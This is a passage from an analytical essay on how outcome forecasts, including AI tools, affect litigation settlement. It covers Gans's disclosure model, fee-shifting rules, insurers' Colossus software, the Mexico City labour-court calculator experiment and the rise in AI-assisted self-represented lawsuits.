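Gans expects the main results to hold if the forecast is imperfect, though buyers would pay less for it. This seems right about disclosure. The tool in the first example gave imperfect forecasts of 80% and 40%, and silence still revealed the bad result. But a plaintiff with a 40% forecast has a claim worth $30,000 and won't drop it. In the running example, the two sides would also have to give the forecast a weight of at least 25% before they could settle. If it is too weak to deserve that much weight, they go to trial anyway and the buyer has wasted the money.

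A more serious problem arises when the side with the forecast cannot prove it was obtained fairly. Someone can edit a chatbot's answer, leave unfavorable facts out of the question, or ask repeatedly until it gives a favorable number. If weak plaintiffs can produce an 80% forecast as easily as strong ones, the defendant should ignore these forecasts and offer $30,000, and half the cases go to trial as before. A neutral service could prevent this by running one forecast on a case file both sides have agreed on and sending them both the result.

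A litigant's silence about a forecast is hard to interpret when the other side doesn't know whether the litigant bought one. In Gans's model, everyone knows what the forecast is worth to each side, so people can tell from the price who has bought it. Gans expects sellers to prefer subscriptions, which would prevent that inference. Engstrom and Gelbach similarly note that when a defendant shows no forecast, the plaintiff may be unable to tell whether the defendant got an unwelcome result or never used the software.

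Suppose half of the plaintiffs in the first example have secretly bought the tool, and those with an 80% forecast show it. Among the rest, a third have a 40% forecast and two-thirds have none. The defendant does best to offer all of them $50,000, which gives a plaintiff with a 40% forecast $20,000 more than she expects to net at trial. If more than three-quarters of plaintiffs buy the tool, a plaintiff who shows no forecast is so likely to have a bad one that the defendant offers only $30,000. Plaintiffs who never bought the tool refuse that and go to trial, because they still expect to net $50,000 there.

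### Whether courts should require disclosure

American courts give parties a good deal of protection for keeping a forecast secret. Under the work-product doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *Hickman v. Taylor* in 1947, a party can usually withhold material it prepared for litigation. This gives parties more reason to prepare well, because opponents can't copy their work. Engstrom and Gelbach expect litigants to start asking for each other's software outputs, and judges to have to decide when to relax the doctrine.

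A duty to disclose forecasts would change little if the other side could already infer them from silence, as in Gans's model. It would matter more when purchases are secret, but it would also weaken the incentive to buy forecasts. For disputes over which court should hear a case, Engstrom and Gelbach discuss a milder rule that would require parties to disclose only whether they had used predictive software. That rule would be enough in the example above, because a defendant who knew which plaintiffs had the tool could again treat their silence as a sign of an unfavorable forecast and make a fair offer to everyone else.

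In a 1989 model of compulsory disclosure by Joel Sobel, which Daughety and Reinganum summarize, the defendant must reveal its private information if the plaintiff rejects its first offer. This requirement always makes trial less likely, and the plaintiff gains while the defendant loses. Defendants with the best software would therefore have a reason to oppose such a rule even though it saves money overall.

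### What changes when the loser pays

Gans also compares the American rule with the English rule, but the comparison contains errors. Write C for the combined trial costs, c_P + c_D. Under the English rule, as shown earlier, the parties can settle if (p_P − p_D)(J + C) is no larger than C, which is the same as

(p_P − p_D)·J ≤ (1 − p_P + p_D)·C

The last bracket in the working paper, 1 − p_P − p_D, must have a sign error. As written, two parties who both put the plaintiff's chance at 60% could not settle, because the left side would be zero and the right side −$6,000. But parties who agree on that chance can always settle.

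According to the first half of the paper's third proposition, the highest price a seller could charge for a forecast is higher under the English rule when the parties would have settled without one. This remains true after the correction. For parties at 60% and 45%, the top price is $10,250 under the American rule and $15,750 under the English rule.

According to the second half, the price is lower under the English rule when the parties would have gone to trial. This is false in the running example.

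| Cost rule | Most the plaintiff would pay | Most the defendant would pay |
|---|---|---|
| American | $13,750 | $18,250 |
| English | $18,750 | $5,250 |

The English rule lowers the forecast's value to the defendant, who already expects the plaintiff to pay for the trial. But it raises the value to the plaintiff by (1 − p_P)·c_D, here $5,000, because a forecast that she will lose now also saves her from paying the defendant's costs. The paper's proof wrongly assumes that the rule lowers the value to both sides. The second half of the proposition holds only if the defendant's trial costs are more than (2 − p_P − p_D) / (p_P − p_D) times the plaintiff's. With these beliefs the threshold is 2.25, but in the example the defendant's costs are only twice the plaintiff's. Here the change of rule hardly affects the top price, but it makes the plaintiff the likely buyer instead of the defendant.

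### Who has the tools

Either side can buy the same forecast from these models, but the parties with the most data are those that appear in court repeatedly, such as insurers, large employers and debt collectors. Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, argues that this will tilt litigation further in their favour, mainly because they hold confidential records of past settlements. People outside the insurance industry, for example, can't easily find out how much people usually get for a broken leg.

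One of Engstrom's examples is a system that Walmart developed with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the technology company LegalMation. It reportedly predicts the outcome and cost of employment and slip-and-fall suits, using details such as who the plaintiff's lawyer is. Few people who slip in a store could make a similar prediction, but Walmart can use its own to settle quickly with strong plaintiffs and fight weak ones, as the informed defendant does in Bebchuk's model.

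The imbalance may be worst in routine cases. Lera and colleagues point out that forecasts are likely to be most accurate there, and that in routine state cases the plaintiff is often a company that files in bulk and the defendant a person without a lawyer. Debt collection is the largest example. According to figures Engstrom cites, it grew from about one in nine American civil cases in 1993 to one in four in 2013.

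*AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' firms now also use AI, identifying the cases most likely to produce large jury awards and concentrating on those. An insurer that knows a firm chooses its cases this way has some reason to treat any claim the firm brings as strong, even without seeing a forecast.

Some firms also test their cases on online mock juries of up to 1,200 people, according to Rabb. *JuryBall*, a 2024 book by three trial lawyers, recommends the method for any case worth more than $500,000. It describes a New Mexico sexual-abuse case in which the defense offered $15 million. The plaintiff's lawyers refused because their mock juries indicated that even a bad result at trial would bring at least $77 million. The real jury awarded $485 million.

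The refusal was clearly right in that case, but the lawyers who tell the story are promoting the method and presumably chose a success. If they had shown the defense the $77 million figure, the defense would also have had reason to doubt it. The book advises testing different versions of the argument on new groups until the strongest one emerges, so the final figure may be closer to a best case than to an average. The method is therefore more useful for winning trials than for persuading an opponent to settle.

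Litigation funders have both money and a reason to forecast well. A funder's backing can be evidence to the defendant that a claim is strong, because backing a weak claim as a bluff would cost the funder money. Daughety and Reinganum describe a related model in which plaintiffs can visibly invest in their cases. Plaintiffs with strong claims always invest, but some with weak claims do too as a bluff, so investment is only a partly reliable sign of a strong claim.

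Funding can also make private information irrelevant. In another of their models, the plaintiff takes a loan that she repays only from what she recovers, and the repayment is so large that she would keep nothing after a trial, whatever her claim was worth. Strong and weak plaintiffs then have no reason to make different demands, so they all ask for the average value of such cases and the defendant pays. The result holds for a loan designed to maximize the joint gain of the lender and the plaintiff, and actual contracts may be quite different.

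### Lower payments without more trials

A one-sided advantage can change what people are paid without changing how many cases go to trial. The best-documented example is Colossus, a claim-valuation program that most large American property and casualty insurers have used. According to Engstrom, an adjuster answers questions about the injury, the treatment and who was at fault, and the program turns the answers into a severity score and then a recommended settlement range. Some insurers require adjusters to get a supervisor's approval before going outside that range.

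The insurer Allstate adopted the claims-evaluation program Colossus with help from the consulting firm McKinsey, and a later McKinsey review found that payments on the claims the program evaluated had fallen by about 20%. Some of the fall may reflect fewer payments on exaggerated claims, which would be an improvement. But some insurers reportedly adjusted the program to produce low offers by leaving large verdicts out of its data or cutting every result by 10% to 20%. Claimants couldn't check the offers because they had no comparable data.

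Lower offers may not lead to more trials, because most of these claims are too small to try. The median jury award in a car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which would bring the plaintiff's lawyer about $5,500. With an 80% chance of winning $17,000 and trial costs of $10,000, a plaintiff would net $3,600 on average. She should accept almost any offer above that, even though her expected award before costs is $13,600.

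Colossus uses rules and records of past claims to price claims, not to predict verdicts. Settlement records are especially useful for this because they show what claimants accept. Suppose both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 60%, so the settlement range runs from $50,000 to $80,000. An equal split would give her $65,000. An insurer whose records show that people in her position accept $50,000 can offer that and save $15,000, with no disagreement about the odds and no trial. Forecasts of what the other side will accept mostly move money from one side to the other, while forecasts of what a court will do can cause or prevent trials.

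Engstrom acknowledges that claimants have some information, and that a well-informed defendant will sometimes share what it knows to avoid a costly trial. The lawyers who spoke to Law360 said people now routinely bring AI advice to settlement talks, so the gap in knowledge about courts has probably narrowed since 2023. But a chatbot doesn't have the insurer's settlement records. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, by attorneys at Cohen Ziffer, advises policyholders who sue their insurers to demand the data behind the claims software, since evidence that an insurer designed it to minimize payouts could support a claim of bad faith.

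## The field experiment in Mexico City's labour court

In 2016 the economists Joyce Sadka, Enrique Seira and Christopher Woodruff, working with the Mexico City Labor Court, began giving computed forecasts to randomly chosen litigants. Most of the court's cases are claims by dismissed workers against private employers. The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether forecasts lead to settlement.

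### Simple claims that failed to settle

Mexico has no unemployment insurance, so severance pay is the main protection for people who lose their jobs. A worker dismissed for almost any reason can claim at least 90 days' wages from the employer. In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from CSAE, an Oxford University research centre, Sadka says typical claimants were about 30, earned $500 to $700 a month and had held the job for about 18 months.

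Only about 55% of the court's claims settled early, according to Sadka and colleagues, compared with 79% of dismissal suits in Australia, 80% in the United States and 90% in Sweden. The claims were small and simple, so nearly all of them should have settled early. The court received more than 35,000 cases a year and closed fewer than 30,000.

Going to trial was a poor option for workers. A judgment took 2.4 years on average. Employers often denied having employed the worker, or produced a resignation letter that the worker had signed, undated, to get the job. Workers who won still had to collect the money from firms that might have closed or moved their assets. *Labour Justice Reform in Mexico* (Sadka and Molina, 2025) reports that 53% of judgments for workers in Mexico City never led to enforcement.

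Sadka and Molina think weak enforcement made employers less willing to settle. But if both sides know enforcement is weak, it should only make settlements smaller, because it lowers both the least a worker should accept and the most an employer will pay. Weak enforcement blocks settlements when employers know how rarely workers collect but workers don't.

Only 27% of workers knew how many days' wages the law guaranteed them, and about half did not know what they were asking for in their own lawsuits. More than 80% were using the court for the first time.

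Both sides were also too confident. In the trial's first phase, workers put their chance of winning at 79%, and employers' lawyers put their side's at 68%. These add up to 147%, so the belief gap was 47 points, wider than in the running example. The researchers' model predicted a 41% chance of the workers winning.

Some of that gap comes from selection, since parties who agreed on the likely outcome had often settled already. But workers who had not yet sued were even more optimistic. They put their chance of winning at 89% on average, while the model estimated a 24% chance that they would collect anything after a judgment. *Information and Lawyer Quality* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2019) reports that 44% of these workers were completely certain they would win.

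### How the calculator worked

The researchers built their forecast, which they called the calculator, from the court's closed cases, using 2,158 for the first version and 5,005 for the later one. For each case they recorded facts from the initial filing, such as the worker's wage, hours, length of service, industry, type of lawyer and list of demands. They also recorded how the case ended and how much the worker collected.

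They then fitted several kinds of model, from ordinary regression to random forests and boosted trees, to 70% of the cases and kept 30% for testing. For each outcome, they used cross-validation, which tests a model on cases left out of its fitting, and chose the model whose predictions correlated best with the real results. Correlation is a weaker test than calibration because a model can score well by putting cases in the right order, even if all its probabilities are too high.

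The forecast fitted on one sheet of paper. A sample from the first phase is for a worker who had earned 350 pesos a day and whose legal minimum was about 44,100 pesos. It gives a 65% chance of a settlement, worth about 26,100 pesos on average, and a 3.4% chance of collecting about 50,900 pesos after a judgment, typically 2.4 years after filing. The worker has a 31% chance of getting nothing, and the expected payment is about 18,700 pesos.

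These figures imply that a worker who does not settle has about a 10% chance of collecting anything, and that continuing the case is worth about 5,000 pesos on average. The comparison is rough, because people who settle may have stronger claims than people who don't. But it shows why seeing the sheet could lead even a confident worker to consider an offer.

A trained assistant spent about five minutes explaining the sheet to whoever was at the hearing and stressed that the figures were averages from closed cases. In the first phase, the assistant also asked whether the parties wanted to delay the hearing and negotiate with one of the court's conciliators, who help the two sides settle.

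In the second phase, at the conciliators' suggestion, each side got a different sheet. Both sheets showed the typical settlement in similar cases. The worker's sheet added the share of workers who collected nothing after a judgment, and the employer's added the average sum collected by workers who won. Each side saw the figures most likely to make it nervous about a trial. In the formula for two forecasts, this makes the plaintiff's forecast lower than the defendant's. That closes the gap faster than a shared forecast would, but it is less neutral.

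A shared sheet might have backfired in that phase because the model gave workers a lower chance of winning than either side did. Workers put it at 80% and employers' lawyers at 60%, but the model's estimate was 33%. An employer who believed the 33% would have offered less.

The calculator's model could not be trained on the roughly 30% of cases filed in 2011 that were still open at the end of 2015. Sadka and colleagues compared 956 of these open cases with the closed ones and found them similar in the facts they could record. The forecasts also reflect the court's failures. If workers lose because they cannot prove wages paid in cash, or win and cannot collect, the model will predict low payments for later workers too. An accurate forecast could therefore lead workers with good claims to accept much less than the law entitles them to. Sadka and colleagues compare this to telling families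 what schooling is worth when the schools are poor, which helps the families decide but doesn't improve the schools.

### The three phases

The court has 20 subcourts, each of which covers certain industries. The trial began in one of them and then widened.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March–May 2016 | October 2016–February 2017 | May 2017–August 2018 |
| Participants | Parties at any hearing in one subcourt | Parties at first hearings in five subcourts | Dismissed workers who had not yet sued |
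| Cases or workers | 636 | 1,096 | 1,929 |
| Number assigned to the calculator | 315 | 768 | 925 |
| Unit of randomization | Case | Day | Day |

In the first phase, the researchers received a list of the next day's hearings each evening and randomly divided the eligible cases into three groups of similar size. One group got the calculator, one had to talk to a conciliator, and one got neither. The table leaves out the conciliator group. The researchers surveyed people before anyone knew who would get a forecast. In the second phase they randomized whole days, and first hearings took place only on Fridays, so there were at most 18 days to assign in each subcourt. Chance differences between the groups are therefore more likely than if the researchers had randomized the same number of cases individually.

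The reported effects are differences between everyone assigned to the calculator and everyone who was not, whether or not they saw the forecast sheet. At least one party saw it in 80% of the assigned cases in the first phase and 87% in the second, so the effect on people who received a forecast was probably somewhat larger.

The researchers also tested whether attention alone could explain the results. In one subcourt, they gave some parties a placebo, a leaflet that looked like the forecast but only advertised the conciliators. It began, "Do you know that you could resolve this conflict today?" The leaflet had no effect on settlement.

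A leaflet is a weak substitute for five minutes with a trained assistant, however, and no group received the same five minutes of attention without a forecast. The conciliator group in the first phase received no forecast, only a brief talk with a conciliator before the hearing. *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped fund the work, reports that this raised same-day settlement by about 5 points, as much as the calculator did. Conciliators may have told people what to expect, which would be an informal forecast, or any serious conversation about settling may have worked.

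### What happened to settlements

The calculator raised settlement rates in all three phases, although the effect in the second was just short of statistical significance.

| | Settled without the calculator | Effect of the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, same day | 6.2% | +5.2 points |
| Phase 2, same day | 16.5% | +3.9 points |
| Phase 3, within two months | 38.7% | +6.4 points |
| Phases 1 and 2, same day, worker present | 23.0% | +15.0 points |
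| Phases 1 and 2, after 42 months, worker present | 49.6% | +8.7 points |

Workers attended only 18% of the hearings in the first two phases, usually leaving the case to their lawyers. The calculator raised the settlement rate from 23% to about 38% when the worker was present, but had almost no effect on same-day settlements when the worker was absent (a difference of 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance).

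In the podcast, Seira says he had not expected this result. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them by chance, so unexpected subgroup results deserve some suspicion. The registration does little to reduce that suspicion, because Bejarano, Sadka and Woodruff (2017) registered the first phase eight months after it ended, and their entry, *Overconfidence and Settlement in a Mexican Labor Court*, already reports the finding about workers' presence. The second phase is more reassuring. It produced an estimate of 14.1 points with the worker present, close to the 15.5 in the first. The second estimate is too imprecise to be convincing by itself, but its agreement with the first is convincing.

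The long-run evidence is weaker than summaries of the trial suggest. For workers who attended, the forecasts' effect on settlement was 15 points on the day and 8.7 points after 42 months, and the second figure is not statistically significant. The effect fell proportionally less for workers with private lawyers, from about 21 points to 15. CSAE quotes Seira as saying that the effect stayed constant for four years, so the forecasts produced new settlements and did not just speed up old ones. The 2020 version of the paper reports that the effect fell only from 13 points to 11 over 42 months, but those figures measure how much larger the effect was when the worker attended than when she did not.

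Averaged over all cases, including the 82% of hearings that workers missed, the same estimates imply almost no effect on settlement after 42 months (−2.2 + 0.18 × 10.9 ≈ −0.2 percentage points), give or take several points. By 2020, 47.8% of calculator cases had settled, against 41.3% of the others, but the two groups are not fully comparable because 71% of the calculator cases came from the second phase, compared with about half of the others. Most likely, the forecasts caused some lasting settlements among workers who received them in person, but there were too few such workers to change the court's overall settlement rate much.

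In the version published in 2024, Sadka and colleagues say that the forecasts nearly double settlement rates. That describes the first phase, where the forecasts added 5 percentage points to a settlement rate of 6%. In the second phase they raised the rate from 16.5% to about 20%, an increase of less than a quarter. Sadka and Molina put the increase at 33% to 50%. The effect in percentage points was similar in every phase and is the better guide to what another court might expect.

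### Why the worker had to be there

Sadka and colleagues conclude that private lawyers did not pass the forecast on to absent clients. If they had, later settlements would have followed, but none appeared over the next 42 months.

A lawyer can have a financial reason to keep quiet. Private lawyers in this court typically charge about 2,000 pesos ($100) to file a case and then take 30% of whatever the worker collects. Suppose an employer offers 22,000 pesos now, and a trial would bring a 60% chance of 60,000 pesos in two years. The median worker in the researchers' survey discounted the future at 50% a year. At that rate, the worker should settle, because her share of the trial is worth about 11,200 pesos today and her share of the offer is 15,400. Although her lawyer earns a fixed share of what she collects, he does better if she refuses the offer. If he discounts at 20% a year, his share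 of the trial is worth 7,500 pesos today and his share of the offer only 6,600.

Differences in risk add to the conflict between lawyers and workers. The median lawyer surveyed had more than 30 cases open, so one loss mattered little to him, but the worker had only one case. The filing fee also rewards lawyers for bringing weak cases. Among workers with private lawyers in the closed cases, about 40% lost money by suing, after fees. Private lawyers demanded 86% more than public ones in similar cases but recovered no more. Inflated demands may also make settlement less likely, since Silva-Mendez, Sadka and Kaplan found in *Litigation and settlement* that Mexican workers who exaggerated their claims settled less often.

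Some lawyers seem to have sued without telling their clients. Two months after workers visited the court, Sadka and colleagues asked them whether they had sued. Some said no although the court had a lawsuit in their name. Lawyers who found most of their clients through touts on the courthouse steps filed 70% of these suits, but only 22% of the suits that workers knew about. People at the court believe that some lawyers sue secretly, take a payment from the employer and drop the case.

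Another possible explanation is that workers who come to a hearing are readier to settle than those who stay away, and that the forecast works only on them. The court assigns hearing times at random, and workers are more likely to attend the first and last hearings of the day. Sadka and colleagues used this to adjust for attendance, and the result was nearly unchanged. Absence may also have made it harder to sign an agreement on the spot, because at the time lawyers needed the worker to ratify a decision to drop the suit. That could explain the lack of same-day settlements, but not why none followed later.

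It is harder to tell whether lawyers knew better than their clients. In the surveys, workers' lawyers were as overconfident as the workers. But in a separate part of the project, the researchers paid eight labour lawyers, with bonuses for accuracy, to predict the results of old cases from the initial filings. Their predictions of what workers would collect were about right on average. These lawyers weren't representing anyone in the cases. Lawyers in live cases may have known the odds and exaggerated them, or they may have believed what they said, as partisans in the bargaining experiments did. Either way, giving the forecast only to the lawyer had no effect.

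Public lawyers earn a fixed salary and gain nothing from a longer case, so their clients offer a useful comparison. The calculator had no detectable effect on these clients' settlements. This fits the idea that it helps people whose lawyers have kept them uninformed, but only 132 cases had a public lawyer, too few to rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

### Whether the forecast changed anyone's mind

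The best evidence on how much a forecast changes people's estimates, and so narrows the belief gap, comes from the third phase. Assistants at a booth outside the court asked workers for their chance of winning just before and just after explaining the sheet. The average fell from 89% to 83%, about a tenth of the way to the model's 24%, so workers gave the forecast an average weight of about 10%. In the running example, the parties need to give it a weight of 25%.

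Only 30% of workers lowered their estimates, so the average understates how far those workers moved. If nobody raised theirs, they came down by about 20 points, which implies they gave the forecast a weight of about 30%. A minority who took the forecast seriously could therefore account for a 6-point rise in settlements. The true change in estimates may have been smaller, because some workers may have politely repeated something close to the number a friendly assistant had just given them.

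The workers' and the model's estimates may also measure different things. The model's 24% is the chance of collecting money, while a worker who says 89% may be thinking only of the judge's ruling. But workers were too optimistic about rulings as well. Among cases without the calculator that had reached judgment by 2020, judges ruled for the worker in about one in five. Settlement had probably removed some of the stronger claims by then, but hardly enough to make 89% realistic.

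The sheet could also lead to a settlement without changing the worker's estimate, because it told people how long a judgment takes. If the sample worker were certain to win the 50,900 pesos in 2.4 years, the award would be worth about 19,300 pesos today at a discount rate of 50% a year, less than a settlement of 26,100 paid now. A worker who expected a quick trial could learn from the sheet that she should settle, and still believe she would win. The printout in the third phase also gave advice, telling workers that the uncertainty of a lawsuit made settlement talks attractive to both sides.

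Employers attended only 1.4% of hearings, and their lawyers received the sheet on their behalf. The trial did not measure whether employers changed their minds, so it cannot show whether the gap between the two sides closed. It shows only that workers' expectations moved a little towards the forecast and that more cases settled. In the calculator group, 29% of settlements were within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% in the other group, so the parties did not simply adopt the printed figure.

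### Whether workers gained

More settlements help a court with a backlog, but they could hurt workers who give up good claims. Sadka and colleagues compared what workers in the two groups received after lawyers' fees, adjusted for delay. Among workers who attended the hearing, the average was about 100 pesos higher with the calculator, on a base of about 7,800, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

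The average payout hardly changed, but when Sadka and colleagues used a measure that gives more weight to small sums, the calculator had a clear positive effect for workers who attended. Both results could hold if some workers who would have lost got a modest settlement, while a few who would have won a large award settled for less. In the raw count, judgments that left the worker with nothing fell from 27% of cases to 20%. A worker with little savings would probably give up some chance of a large award for a lower risk of getting nothing, so Sadka and colleagues have reason to say that the typical worker gained. The comparison counts court awards in full, although many workers had not collected theirs, so it probably understates the gain from settling.

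Sadka and colleagues also estimate that the calculator shortened cases by almost four months when a worker with a private lawyer attended, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the third phase, two months after the visit, workers who had received a forecast were about 7 percentage points less likely to have stopped paying for a basic service such as electricity or rent, and about 7 points less likely to have run short of money for food. They were no more likely to have found a job, and their slightly higher happiness could be due to chance. J-PAL's *Information and mediation to improve labor courts*, a policy case study from 2020, makes stronger claims, including that payouts were worth more and workers were happier. Those claims cover the conciliators as well as the forecast, and Sadka and colleagues' figures for the forecast do not support them.

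### Reaching workers before their lawyers

In the third phase, the researchers met workers before they had a lawyer, so that no lawyer could influence them. Sadka and colleagues (2019) report on one group that received only the forecast and another that also received a letter inviting the employer to meet a court conciliator about a week later. They measured whether workers said they had reached an agreement with the employer.

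| | Agreement within two weeks | Agreement within two months |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information only | 32% | 50% |
| Effect of the forecast | None | +5 points |
| Effect of the forecast and the appointment | +8 points | +16 points |

Adding the appointment roughly tripled the forecast's effect, perhaps because it gave workers something to do next. It also reduced the share who talked to any lawyer by 20 percentage points. The researchers report no group that received the letter without the forecast, so the appointment may account for most of the effect. Sadka and Molina report that about half of the workers with a letter met their employer, and that 70% of those settled the same day.

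The forecast also affected which lawyers people hired. Without it, 7% of workers sued with a lawyer they found on the courthouse steps. The forecast roughly halved that share, and more workers went to established private firms. In the court's old cases, lawyers from the steps settled about 9 percentage points less often than other private lawyers, and their clients were about 10 points more likely to lose money. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2025) confirm in *Accessing Higher Quality Justice* that workers who knew the likely outcome hired better lawyers and were more satisfied with them. The researchers also helped a second group meet free public lawyers. This group used those lawyers more but was no more satisfied.

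A forecast may therefore help people more before they hire a lawyer than after, because someone with a realistic idea of her claim can recognize a lawyer who exaggerates it.

### From the trial to the law

Mexico's 2019 labor law requires workers to try conciliation before they sue and to attend in person. A lawyer may accompany them but cannot represent them. Sadka, who helped draft the law, and Molina trace these rules to the finding that forecasts failed when only lawyers received them. The new conciliation centers must give both sides neutral legal information, but they do not have to forecast the outcome of the case.

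Nationally, the share of disputes that settled before a lawsuit rose from 72% in 2018 to 83% in 2024. But the number of these settlements fell from about 576,000 to 452,000, while new lawsuits fell from about 227,000 to 95,000. The share rose because fewer people sued, and some of those who didn't may have given up. Sadka and Molina complain that some labor courts, eager to avoid new cases, wrongly send workers back to repeat the conciliation stage. The pandemic also occurred in the middle of this period, and there is no comparison group, so these figures are weak evidence of the law's effect and no evidence about forecasts.

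Randomized trials in courts are rare. A review that Sadka and colleagues cite found 50 in the American legal system between 1963 and 2015, most of them about mediation and similar programs, with mixed results. Mediation raised settlement in workers' compensation cases in Baltimore but had no effect in civil cases in North Carolina or Minnesota. No one seems to have run a randomized trial of case-specific forecasts in a court outside Mexico City. The evidence from live cases therefore comes from people who mostly did not know what they were legally owed. Litigants with good advice would probably learn less from the same forecast.

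## Effects on costs, new claims and the law itself

The calculator in Mexico City changed litigants' expectations but not the cost of a lawsuit. The AI tools in wider use change both, since a chatbot that estimates a plaintiff's chances can also draft her complaint. Cheaper litigation weakens the main reason to settle, which is to avoid the cost of a trial.

### Cheaper trials and the settlement range

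If AI halves both sides' costs in the running example, to $5,000 for the plaintiff and $10,000 for the defendant, the parties can settle only if their estimates are within 15 points of each other, down from 30. They start 40 points apart, so to settle, both must now give a shared forecast a weight of at least 62.5%, up from 25%. Parties who start 20 points apart could previously settle without a forecast, but will now go to trial unless both give one a weight of at least 25%.

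More trials don't necessarily mean more spending. In Priest and Klein's model, a case exactly on the legal standard goes to trial 24.5% of the time at the old costs and 36% at the new ones. Each trial costs half as much, so average trial spending on such a dispute falls from $7,350 to about $5,400. Spending can rise on smaller claims. For a $50,000 claim, the chance of a trial rises from 8% to 24.5%, and average spending from $2,400 to about $3,700. These figures leave out the time of judges and jurors, which the public pays for.

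It is unclear whether AI has made lawsuits cheaper. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, matched 46 million docket entries to federal civil cases. Before ChatGPT, cases with a self-represented party averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days. By the spring of 2025, they averaged 23.3. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Each document now takes less work to write, but the other side has more of them to read and answer. Shah and Levy worry about an arms race, which one would also expect from Depoorter and De Mot's point that parties choose how much to spend.

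People who pay for expensive lawyers have probably saved the least. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026), the largest American law firms reported 13% more revenue in 2025, while their billable hours stayed nearly flat. For now, the clearest savings are for people who represent themselves.

When only the plaintiff's costs fall, some weak claims become worth bringing. A plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning $100,000 would lose $5,000 on average by going to trial at a cost of $10,000, so her threat to do so is not credible. If a chatbot cuts her cost to $1,000, she expects to gain $4,000. The defendant still faces $20,000 in costs plus an expected judgment of $5,000, and would pay up to $25,000 to avoid trial. A settlement halfway between $4,000 and $25,000 gives her $14,500 for a claim worth $5,000 on average before costs.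 Defendants who expect many such claims may refuse to settle to discourage others, and a court may dismiss the case before the defendant has spent much.

### Who is filing the new suits

For two decades, people without lawyers filed or defended about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in the year to September 2025. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year before 2023, then rose to 27,370, 31,478 and 41,490.

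Nearly all of the increase came from self-represented plaintiffs. The number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly, and filings by lawyers held steady. The growth was concentrated in types of case where people already often went without lawyers, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. Patent and product liability suits saw little growth. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

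Other courts report similar growth. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips found that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025 (Strom, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, 2026). Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases involving self-represented people in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, but its figures do not link the rise to AI (EconoTimes, *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants*, 2026).

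AI is the most likely cause of the American increase, but everyone got chatbots at once, so there is no clean comparison group. Zhang, Esposito and Yang used prisoners as the comparison group because they presumably have much less access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than in prisoners' petitions, or by 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. A change in the law that affected only people outside prison could produce the same result, but it would have to affect many unrelated kinds of case in nearly every state.

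Detecting AI in the complaints themselves is harder. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of a sample of federal complaints from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that nobody had benchmarked the detector on legal text. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, which partly answers this objection. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers then calibrated their method on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly came from AI, and found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from the county.

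In Zhang, Esposito and Yang's model, people bring new claims when drafting takes less work. A person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, go alone or give up. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone alone wins 20% of the time and puts in work worth $3,000. Going alone is the best choice only for claims between $15,000 and $17,500. If AI cuts the work to $1,000, it becomes the best choice from $5,000 to $22,500. Most of the added claims brought without a lawyer are small ones that people would have abandoned. A few come from people who would have hired a lawyer and now accept a much lower chance of winning to save the fee.

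The new claims seem about as weak as the old ones. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and wins stayed below 1%. *The New Pro Se* reports that courts dismissed 61% of the complaints that look AI-written, compared with 54% of the others. But 79% of those complaints came from people with no earlier case in the sample, compared with 70% of the rest, so inexperience may explain some of the difference.

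None of these studies observed whether a chatbot had told plaintiffs their odds. In principle, accurate forecasts should deter hopeless claims and encourage good ones that people had underrated, so they could raise or lower the number of suits. The large increase in filings, with no improvement in results, suggests that easier drafting has so far mattered more than good forecasting.

PYMNTS reports that AI also makes it cheaper for law firms that work for a share of the winnings to build cases that would not previously have justified the expense, though its sources are mostly in the insurance business. Better forecasts could also uncover neglected kinds of claim that lawyers might otherwise find only by accident. Alexander gives the example of Gregg Shavitz, a Florida injury lawyer who happened to discover that his clients had unpaid wage claims and built one of the country's busiest practices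 on them.

### Fewer rulings to learn from

A settlement usually ends a case without a public record of who would have won or what the defendant paid. Each settlement that a forecast brings about leaves one less ruling for later forecasts to use. Suppose a system estimates a plaintiff's chance of winning from the 50 most similar judgments, and plaintiffs won about half of them. Chance alone will typically put the estimate off by 7 percentage points. If half of those disputes had settled instead, 25 judgments would remain and the typical error would be 10 points.

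The disputes that still reach judgment would also be harder to predict, since parties settle most easily when the outcome is clear. The tools' measured accuracy could then fall, even if they were as good as before, because their forecasts had helped the more predictable cases settle.

However, rulings in close cases are more informative than rulings in easy ones. In the example of the speeding driver, a forecaster learns almost nothing about where the limit lies from a ruling that 50 miles per hour was too fast, but a great deal from a ruling about 31 miles per hour. Losing rulings in easy cases is therefore less damaging than the number lost suggests. The greater danger is that judges or juries change their views and there are too few recent rulings for anyone to notice.

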